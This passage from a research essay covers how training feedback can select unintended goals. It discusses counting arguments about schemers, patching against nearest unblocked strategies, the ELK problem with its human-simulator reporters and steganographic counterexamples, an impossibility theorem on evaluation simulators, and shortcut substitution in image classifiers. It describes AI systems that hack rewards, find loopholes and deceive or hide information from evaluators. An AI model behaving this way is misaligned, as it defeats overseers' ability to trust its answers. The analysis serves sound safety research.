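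When applied to goals, the same calculation can favor either the intended model or schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify. Schemers as a group need almost no bits for their goals, because nearly any goal will do, but a schemer also needs whatever makes it perform well in training for the sake of its goal. If this takes 20 bits, schemers as a group are 1,024 times more likely than the intended model, and if it takes 40 bits, they are 1,024 times less likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

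Another answer defends the hazy version. Expecting networks to overfit was reasonable before anyone had seen large ones trained. The discovery that they often generalize shows that training has a useful bias, but not that the bias favors the intended goal. An overfitted model fails on new data from the training source, while a schemer or a grass detector can do well on it. Belrose and Pope also argued that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle cues. If correct, this is a reason to expect fewer schemers, but not fewer ordinary proxies, which don't require such abrupt changes.

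*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a later blog post, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. A reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any procedure that wasn't designed to favor them. The author replied that legs would be rare among randomly chosen genomes for intelligent animals, yet evolution produces them readily. The author thinks counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the thing counted is from how training works.

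None of this refutes the premise that many goals are compatible with good training performance, and the retraining experiments support it for simpler rules. But the existence of more goals of one kind doesn't show that training is more likely to produce that kind without estimates of how much of parameter space each kind fills and how training differs from a random draw. Belrose and Pope's objection refutes the strict argument, but it doesn't establish that unintended goals are unlikely.

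### When the proxy is simpler

Simplicity bias helps a developer only when the intended strategy is simpler than its rivals. If a proxy takes 10 bits to specify and the intended rule takes 20, a random draw is 1,024 times as likely to produce the proxy. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned position and ignored shape in the drawings of stars and moons. Recognizing a cow from any angle probably also takes more bits than recognizing green texture.

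No single ranking of rules by simplicity applies to every model. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, define a function's complexity by the share of parameter space that approximates it to within an error ε. If that share shrinks like εᶜ as ε gets smaller, the complexity is c. For a network with one hidden layer, under their assumptions about the weight distribution, c is the number of bends (changes of slope) in the function's graph. For a weighted sum of ten fixed curves, c is about 10 for every function. Reducing ε tenfold therefore cuts the share for a graph with two bends about a hundredfold in the network, but in the weighted sum it cuts the share for even a flat line about ten-billionfold. Only the network is therefore biased toward functions with few bends.

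Changing how a model stores its weights can reverse which strategy is more likely, even if the model can still represent the same functions. In the earlier example with two equal inputs, any weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1 fit the data. If each weight comes from a standard normal distribution, weights near (0.5, 0.5) are about 1.3 times as likely as weights near (0.99, 0.01), so a draw slightly favors averaging the inputs. If each weight is instead the product of two numbers from that distribution, weights near (0.99, 0.01) become about 2.4 times as likely as weights near (0.5, 0.5), because such products are often close to zero. The model now tends to rely on one input, but that input is as likely to be x2 as x1, even if the developer intended x1.

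Real architectures have similar effects that are harder to calculate. In the bracket experiments, depth and weight decay changed which rule transformers learned, and LSTMs favored the longer of the two rules. Earlier training can also change which rule is easiest to learn. In the experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, two copies of a language model learned different things from the same cheese preferences because they had first trained on different documents. Developers who want honest answers may face the same difficulty if predicting what a human judge would believe is simpler for a model than reporting what it has worked out.

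## Thought experiments and proofs about what feedback can settle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued that if a capable system is penalized for bad behavior, it will tend to switch to the most similar behavior that the penalty doesn't cover. He made the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The article's main example is a hypothetical story.

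### Patching a goal

Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, which it measures by the state of their brains. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable through the programmers' work, it finds new options, and the programmers penalize each bad plan.

| The system's plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
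| Give people cocaine | Giving people any drug on a list of banned ones |
| Develop a new drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Machines in general doing so |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Advertise heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

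After the last patch, the system goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a plan that none of the patches cover, which is to alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of opiates.

To see why the patches fail, suppose the system scores heroin at 95, cocaine at 94 and taking out the garbage at 20. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −5, which puts cocaine first. Taking out the garbage comes first only when penalties cover every available option that scores above 20, and each increase in capability can add more such options. The replacement tends to resemble the blocked plan because similar plans usually score high for the same reasons.

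The argument assumes that the system searches for whatever scores best, and that it has too many options for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Nobody can make such a check for every way of drugging people. The argument also assumes that the programmers cannot specify exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches against bad moves, because its programmers can define checkmate.

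Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with the argument in the comments on the article, but thought it counted mainly against one design, a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. He thought that design looked "totally doomed" and expected reasonable people to explore others. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preferred alternative, systems that act in ways a human overseer would approve of, would probably also end up maximizing something over many options.

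This pattern has occurred in practice. In a naval wargame, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that damaged warships could trade places with undamaged ones held back as fuel tenders. The organizers then made swaps take time, but Lenat wrote that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching on a 30-billion-parameter language model. They trained it to propose strategies in simulated regulatory settings, rewarding proposals that followed the rules and scored well. Whenever a proposal exploited a loophole, they patched the rules and continued training. For 32 of the settings, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered 61 percent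 of those loopholes, although they never instructed it to find any. After new patches, the model moved on to subtler loopholes, and the process did not settle.

The patches explain only part of this result. When Liu and colleagues sampled an equal number of proposals from the same model without patches or further training, it found 54 percent of the loopholes. Their reward also gave extra credit for beating the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep searching.

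### Learning the point of a patch

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that a system might learn the general point behind a set of patches. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and, after the next patch, a red one. If the robot treated the patches as examples, it could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even a single patch requires some generalization, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches would let a system work out very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children, but also asked whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

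Under this proposal, the patches become training data, and the outcome depends on which generalization training favors. "Don't break vases" has the advantage of being simpler than a long list of colors. But "don't break anything the owner will miss" fits the same patches, and the unwanted rule may sometimes be simpler than the intended one. For instance, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards may be that they come from the button.

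### Honest answers and expected answers

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a similar ambiguity in training a system to answer questions. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and also to answer questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will also answer harder questions well.

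Christiano's "intended policy" is to answer honestly, to the best of the AI's ability. The "instrumental policy" is to give whatever answer scores well in training, which here means predicting what a human would say. Both policies give the same answers to questions that people get right. They differ on questions where people would be wrong or unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a question about a merger with no public signs.

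Mistakes in the training answers favor the instrumental policy. Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no answers and make 100 mistakes, all from a predictable bias. A model that predicts the labelers can match all 10,000 labels. An honest model would have to store the 100 mistakes as exceptions to match them all, which takes about 800 bits. With ten times as many answers and the same error rate, the exceptions take about 8,000 bits. So even if the honest policy is simpler by some fixed amount, enough data with predictable errors will cancel that advantage.

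The instrumental policy can also have an advantage when the labels are perfect. An AI that makes money may already need to predict people, and it can reuse that ability to predict their answers. To answer honestly, it may need new machinery that translates its knowledge into ordinary language. If the new machinery takes 10,000 bits and reusing the model of people takes 1,000, the random draw described in the previous section would favor the instrumental policy by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. These numbers are illustrative, and translation could instead take fewer bits than reusing the model of people.

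### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this concern into a research problem, usually called ELK. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI took a given series of actions. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture.

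To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would answer every question correctly in those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

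| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | no | yes |

To make the difference precise, the report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position in space, while the human's has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and picks the matching value in the human's net. The human simulator passes the predicted video through the human's net and reports the conclusion.

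The training data cannot include reliable labels for thefts that nobody can detect, so both reporters have the same loss. One remedy is for a trusted person to tamper with the camera in ways that would fool an observer, then label the results. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But if a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, a reporter that checks for all hundred would still match every label. It would miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands, while the direct translator would report the attack.

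Penalizing complicated reporters isn't a reliable solution either. The human simulator has to contain a human's model of the world, which doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator may have to become more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, until simulating a human is simpler.

These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method. One researcher proposes a training strategy, another looks for a plausible scenario in which it selects a bad reporter, and one such scenario is enough to reject the strategy. Rejection shows that a strategy could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that some strategy works even in the worst case.

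### Four proposals and the reporters that defeat them

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the bad reporters that serve as counterexamples to them. A proposal could win a prize if it overcame every counterexample the center had already listed, even if the judges then found a new one.

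One group of proposals would reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video is the same. This would count against the human simulator, which always gives the same answer for the same video. But another bad reporter can earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would think there was a 5 percent chance of theft, this reporter answers "no, it's gone" in about 5 percent of such cases, whether or not a theft took place.

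Many contestants therefore proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A second AI with limited computing power would have difficulty using random answers. But a reporter could still pass by hiding information in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in 16 ways, the choice of phrase carries 4 bits, while an honest yes or no carries at most 1. Developers can remove differences in wording and check that answers are consistent, but a reporter might then encode the information in claims that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center thought this last counterexample required a substantial extra assumption, that there is an efficient way to encode useful information in a consistent story. It awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of reporter could defeat.

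Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief repeatedly steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a false picture. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, and this time halves with each attempt. By the tenth, it takes about 2 milliseconds, short enough to fit between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports all ten thefts. The human simulator reports the first nine but claims that the diamond is safe on the tenth, and the penalty is meant to catch this jump.

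To apply the penalty, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes that state, even though it describes a very different world. Honest answers must then change a lot in response to a small change in state, so the original human simulator may receive the smaller penalty.

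Several contestants suggested training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the one before, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. If developers then penalize changes from one reporter to the next, updating the translator might always be easier than switching to human simulation. This would exclude a reporter that simulates humans from the start, but it might not exclude a hybrid. A later predictor may begin to use a second, quite different way of predicting the world, which the old translator cannot translate. If the new translation is complex, the easiest reporter may keep translating the old representations and simulate a human for the new ones.

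This hybrid resembles conditional retention because its honesty depends on how the predictor happens to represent a fact. All these counterexamples assume that a bad reporter needs fewer resources than direct translation in at least some cases, but nobody has measured what either one needs in a large model.

### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved an impossibility result for a formal version of the problem. They describe the world as variables linked by cause and effect, and the developers can observe only some of these variables. A distributional shift changes how some variables behave, such as when weather reports start coming from a hotter country.

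They define an agent as a function that assigns a policy to every possible shift. An agent is robustly capable if each of those policies achieves the highest possible expected score under its shift. It can also be robustly capable on a limited set of shifts, S, such as those available for training.

A training strategy consists of an objective that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under shifts in S, and an algorithm that uses the data to turn an initial agent into a trained one. The strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either.

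Goal-environment ambiguity exists when two objectives have the same optimal policies under every shift in S. Training data from S then cannot show which objective an optimal agent is pursuing.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which the agent considers most likely. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes repeat a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honesty, provided that whoever gives the rewards can recognize the truth.

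The main example is an AI that uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind to answer questions about the weather. The AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If developers check its answers against another weather station, a robustly capable agent ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from its other information.

A variation on this example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the developers see only the same report and trust the gauge. The gauge works perfectly during training, so an agent that reports the actual wind and an agent that reports what the developers will conclude both get full marks. Later, in a place where 70 percent of days are windy, the gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the other measurements reveal nothing about wind, the honest agent, knowing about the jam, answers "windy" every day. It is right 70 percent of the time, but the developers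 would mark every answer wrong. The other agent answers "no wind" every day and gets full marks, though it is right only 30 percent of the time. Friedl and colleagues call this second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. The concept generalizes the human simulator to any process that grades answers.

The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes under the shifts in S but makes some under at least one other shift, and uses a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on S. Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

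1. Let one objective reward the correct answer and another reward the answer the evaluator would give. The evaluator is always right under the shifts in S, so both objectives have the same optimal policies there.
2. Consider an agent that is optimal for the second objective under every possible shift. Under the shifts in S it is also optimal for the first, so it is robustly capable there by the developers' own standard.
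3. The training strategy is indifferent between such agents, so it may produce this one.
4. Under some shift outside S the evaluator makes a mistake, and the agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the correct one.

The example with two equal inputs has the same structure. If x1 is the correct answer and x2 is the evaluator's answer, training data in which the two always agree cannot determine which one a model returns.

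A companion theorem covers the evaluator's mistakes during training. If agents can predict these mistakes, then, under certain conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. In the weather example, this would happen if the gauge had jammed during training and the developers had kept trusting it. Random mistakes do less harm. If developers misjudge one in ten yes-or-no answers at random, a correct answer still earns the reward 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent.

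### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty that the result will be honest, without giving a probability that it won't be. Its conclusion would be the same whether training produced an evaluation simulator in one run out of a billion or in nearly every run. The proof assumes that the strategy might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, so it mainly has to show that an evaluation simulator is such an agent.

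The theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, which is narrower than the abstract's claim that no strategy relying only on feedback about behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. It therefore doesn't rule out training that reliably favors honest agents, perhaps because translation is simpler than simulating an evaluator. Developers would need evidence of such a bias from outside the training scores.

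The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. If developers could tell from the internals that a model was simulating its evaluator, they could reject it even though its answers were perfect. The ELK prize counterexamples suggest this might be difficult, since many of the proposals they defeat already use the predictor's internal state. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover cases like the vault example, where differences in concepts make direct translation hard.

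*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar theorem about testing models that can detect signs of evaluation. If two hypotheses about such a model's alignment predict the same behavior in every situation the evaluators observe but different behavior elsewhere, those observations cannot show which is true. The paper describes this as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result.

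Better feedback can still rule out particular evaluation simulators. If developers know the real wind on a day when the gauge is wrong, and train on that day, a model that relies on the gauge loses reward. The input (1, −1) played the same role in the example with two equal inputs. But the theorem also applies to the improved evaluator if that evaluator would still make mistakes under some shift that training doesn't include.

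## Suppressing shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers allow the most controlled tests of substitution, because researchers can build shortcuts into the pictures and make each one misleading in turn. Most early studies used datasets with one known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) instead gave classifiers two shortcuts and tried to suppress one. The title refers to the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up, much as suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another.

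### Two shortcuts in one picture

The UrbanCars dataset consists of composite pictures with a car in the middle, a background scene and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the car in 95 percent of the 8,000 training pictures (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The second object also matches in 95 percent (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). These two shortcuts vary independently, so both point to the wrong class in only 20 pictures (0.25 percent). The test set contains every combination equally often.

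Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with four methods that use labels for a known shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent when the four methods had labels for the background but not for the object.

| Training method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
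| Focus on the group with the highest loss | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Separate output layer for each background | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Balanced subset of the data | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |

When the four methods had labels only for the background, they all helped on pictures where only the background was misleading, but they hurt on pictures where only the object was. The drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object, measured from each model's accuracy on the familiar mix of pictures, grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2. When the methods had labels only for the object, the drop caused by a misleading background grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. With labels for both shortcuts, every method reduced every drop.

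The last column of the table shows that every method raised accuracy when both shortcuts misled, which makes the drop in accuracy when only the object misled harder to interpret. The classifier may have come to rely more on the object, which would be substitution. Or it may have relied on the object as much as before, but made less use of the matching background to correct the error.

Methods that work without labels had similar side effects. Several of them guess which pictures go against a shortcut from the mistakes of a partly trained model. After one pass through the data, an ordinary classifier's outputs matched the background in 82.6 percent of balanced test pictures and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. With the one-pass model, a method called EIIL left a drop of 4.2 points for a misleading background and 24.7 for a misleading object.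 With the two-pass model, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8 points. The number of passes, which has no obvious connection to either shortcut, therefore determined which one EIIL suppressed.

General-purpose techniques can also weaken one shortcut while strengthening another. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, more than halved the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object. But it raised the drop caused by a misleading background to 45 points, almost three times the drop under ordinary training.

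### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet's training set, many pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. The researchers made a new test set, ImageNet-W, by putting a similar watermark on every validation picture. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent overall, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Larger models, including some pretrained on billions of pictures, were also affected, but less.

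Training on pictures with altered textures made classifiers less dependent on texture. But adding a watermark then raised their accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without this training, perhaps because altering textures makes watermarks stand out more. This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars results because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so the 6-point difference is three pictures, and many of the other increases on ImageNet were below 10 percent.

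The researchers' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each kind of altered picture. Another component estimates which kind a new picture most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drops to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method requires developers to know the types of shortcut in advance. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that such tests check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it uses meaningful features.

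### An additive rule

*MiMu* (2025), which presents another method for suppressing several shortcuts, still listed the interaction between shortcuts as an open question. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) answers it for a simple linear classifier.

In Alavi's model, the label is either +1 or −1. The classifier receives several shortcuts and one core feature, which the developers intend it to use. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability p, independently of the other features once the label is fixed. The salience of a feature is its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Salience is 0 for a feature that is right half the time, about 1 for one that is right 73 percent of the time, about 2 for 88 percent and about 2.5 for 92 percent.

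To suppress a shortcut, developers edit the training inputs so that the shortcut takes random values while the label stays the same. Alavi calls such a shortcut "covered". A flip group is a set of inputs on which certain shortcuts point to the wrong label, while the core and all other shortcuts point to the right one. If K is the set of covered shortcuts and F is the set that misleads, the classifier's margin on the group is

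M(K, F) = s_core + (sum of s_j over uncovered shortcuts not in F) − (sum of s_j over uncovered shortcuts in F).

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive. Because the features are independent given the label, their evidence adds up, and by Bayes' theorem the best classifier weights each feature by its own log odds. A randomized shortcut has log odds of 0, so it gets a weight of 0 and the other weights stay the same.

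Suppose the core has salience 1 and the two shortcuts have saliences 2 and 2.5. The table gives the margins.

| Suppressed | Neither misleads | Only first misleads | Only second misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| First | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only the second shortcut misleads, the original classifier has a margin of 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5 and is correct. Suppressing the first shortcut changes the margin to 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and makes the classifier wrong, because the first shortcut happened to favor the correct answer on these inputs. The second shortcut's weight has not changed, but a developer who tested only this group might conclude that the classifier had begun to rely on it more. When both shortcuts mislead, suppressing the first improves the margin from −3.5 to −1.5, although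 the answer is still wrong. Suppressing both gives a margin of 1 for every group.

Suppressing a shortcut with salience s makes the model start misclassifying a group exactly when the shortcut pointed to the correct label in that group and the group's margin was above 0 but no greater than s. The margin is lowest where every remaining shortcut misleads. There it equals the core feature's salience minus the total salience of those shortcuts, so it rises each time developers suppress another one. Accuracy on the worst group therefore never falls, even when accuracy on other groups does.

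The UrbanCars results fit this account. Accuracy rose when both shortcuts misled, so if the additive rule holds and the core kept its weight, the object gained less weight than the background lost. This limits how much substitution could have occurred but doesn't rule it out.

Alavi's result depends on the shortcuts being independent given the label, as they are in UrbanCars. Suppose instead that two shortcuts are exact copies and their shared evidence is worth 2. A classifier might give each a weight of 1. If developers randomize one copy, the best weight for the other becomes 2 and the core's weight stays the same, so the remaining shortcut truly substitutes for the randomized one. Shortcuts in real photographs may well be correlated in this way, since grass, fences and daylight often appear together.

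Alavi derives the same additive rule for training data in which the core and all the uncovered shortcuts are always right. On such data, gradient descent approaches the classifier that separates the two labels by the widest margin, and a feature's salience is the square of its magnitude. Suppressing a shortcut does increase relative reliance on the remaining ones. In one example with three shortcuts and a weight vector of fixed length 1, suppressing the first shortcut raised the second's share of the vector from 0.47 to 0.55. But the core's share rose by the same factor, from 0.58 to 0.69, so the ratio between the two did not change.

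### When partial suppression is enough

The classifier is correct on every flip group exactly when the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. In the example above, the core's salience of 1 is less than that of either shortcut, so developers must suppress both. If the core had salience 2.2, they could suppress only the second shortcut, which would leave 2. Suppressing only the first would leave 2.5, which exceeds 2.2. The smallest sufficient set of shortcuts to suppress always consists of the most salient ones.

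Alavi tested these predictions on neural networks that learned to tell cats from dogs. Each picture contained four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating), and each shortcut matched the label 95 percent of the time. The animals alone allowed only about 73 percent accuracy, so the core was weaker than every shortcut. By the rule above, suppressing only some of the shortcuts would not be enough.

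| Shortcuts suppressed | Average accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

A developer who removed three of the four shortcuts would have seen almost no improvement in the worst case. Alavi also checked how suppressing each further shortcut changed each group's accuracy, and 97.6 percent of the statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction. When Alavi suppressed a helpful shortcut while another still caused errors, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

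Suppressing a helpful shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average even when every misleading shortcut in the group was already suppressed, contrary to the prediction that it would make no difference. The networks could not recognize every animal, and the helpful shortcuts had been leading to the right answer on the animals the networks missed.

Another result, from one of the five runs, is closer to substitution. The original network hardly used the grating. Changing it moved the network's score by 0.08 on average, less than the score moved after harmless edits such as shifting the picture slightly. After Alavi suppressed the other three shortcuts, changing the grating moved the score by 2.97, more than ten times as much as any harmless edit. Testing only the original network would therefore have missed a shortcut that the retrained network relied on heavily. The linear theory does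 not allow for this, because it gives every predictive shortcut some weight from the start.

Suppressing some shortcuts also did not make the networks avoid others. In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi suppressed four and tested the networks on pictures in which only the other four could mislead them. Average accuracy on these pictures fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent.

The side effects were smaller in a test with photographs of birds. Alavi pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land and added a watermark to some pictures. The background matched the type of bird 95 percent of the time, and the watermark matched it 90 percent of the time.

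| Suppressed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Again, suppressing one shortcut made the classifier worse on images where only the other shortcut was misleading, but by 4 to 6 points rather than tens of points. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and could probably already recognize birds well, which makes the core feature stronger.

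### Faulty edits

Developers increasingly use generative models to edit training pictures and a second model, the validator, to check that each edit leaves the labeled object intact. The validator sometimes accepts an edit that does change the object, such as replacing a waterbird with a landbird while keeping the label "waterbird". Training on such pictures makes the object seem a less reliable predictor of the label than it is.

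If a fraction δ of the edits reverse the core, the share of training pictures in which it matches the label falls from p to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. In the linear model, the classifier stays correct on every flip group as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴿ)

and R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. For p = 0.95, the limit is 7.7 percent if R = 2, 24 percent if R = 1 and 50 percent if R = 0. The more shortcuts developers suppress, the more faulty edits they can tolerate.

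A single faulty edit can make a classifier fail on its worst group if the uncovered shortcuts always predict the right label in the training data. In one simulation with 1,000 training points, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. To illustrate with birds instead of the simulation's abstract features, suppose a faulty edit shows a landbird with the shortcuts of a waterbird and the label "waterbird". In the worst group, the same combination has the label "landbird", so a classifier that fits the edit must get that group wrong. In the simulation, a strong enough penalty on large weights prevented the collapse by keeping the classifier from fitting the edit.

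In the bird photographs, suppressing only the background with 5 percent faulty edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The formula had predicted that the model would tolerate 10 percent faulty edits. Alavi then adjusted the formula because only 21 percent of the birds were waterbirds. This lowered the predicted tolerance to 3 percent, which matched the results. Because the adjustment came after the experiment, the match supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have. In the networks for cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, without the sharp threshold of the linear model.

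### Finding what to suppress

Alavi's procedure for suppressing several shortcuts is called PEEL, short for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn.

1. List candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to pictures and let the validator reject any that seem to change the labeled object.
3. Measure how much each edit changes the model's score, and keep those that change it significantly more than harmless edits do.
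4. Check 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if too many are faulty.
5. Retrain the model on edited pictures, and repeat until no new type passes the test.

Step 3 uses the score because reversing a shortcut can leave the prediction unchanged even when the model relies on that shortcut. Suppose the core contributes 1 to the score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each. When all three favor the correct class, the score is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the prediction. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, a version of PEEL that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The version that measured scores found all eight in every run.

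The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on the new bird dataset, an older bird dataset whose only shortcut is the background, and a rebuilt version of UrbanCars.

| Method | Birds, two shortcuts | Birds, one shortcut | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| Best method using shortcut labels | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
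| PEEL variant, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

Alavi could make exact edits because these pictures are composites, so a background can be replaced without changing the bird or car. Developers can rarely do this with real photographs. MD-PEEL, the variant in the last row, uses two AI models to find candidate shortcuts. One describes pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with pictures it classifies confidently, and the other suggests possible shortcuts based on the differences. When Alavi matched these suggestions to exact edits, accuracy was nearly the same as with a list of shortcuts written by hand.

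The main difficulty with generated edits was that only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted ones changed the background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair color, the generated edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 42.8 percent, slightly below the 44.8 percent from ordinary training.

PEEL also produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the model's error under the edits PEEL has tested. For each type of edit, c is the share of predictions that accepted edits change, and d is an upper estimate of the share of edits that are faulty. The limit is the error on ordinary validation pictures, plus the largest value of c / (1 − d) across all types of edit, plus an allowance for sampling error. For the networks trained on cats and dogs, the average limit was 40 percent and the measured error was 27 percent.

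The certificate covers only the listed edits, applied one at a time. In one linear example, reversing one shortcut gave an error rate of 32.5 percent and reversing another gave 28 percent, but reversing both together gave 100 percent. The guarantee can also fail if the validator tends to reject the edits that would change the model's predictions.

### Penalizing weights

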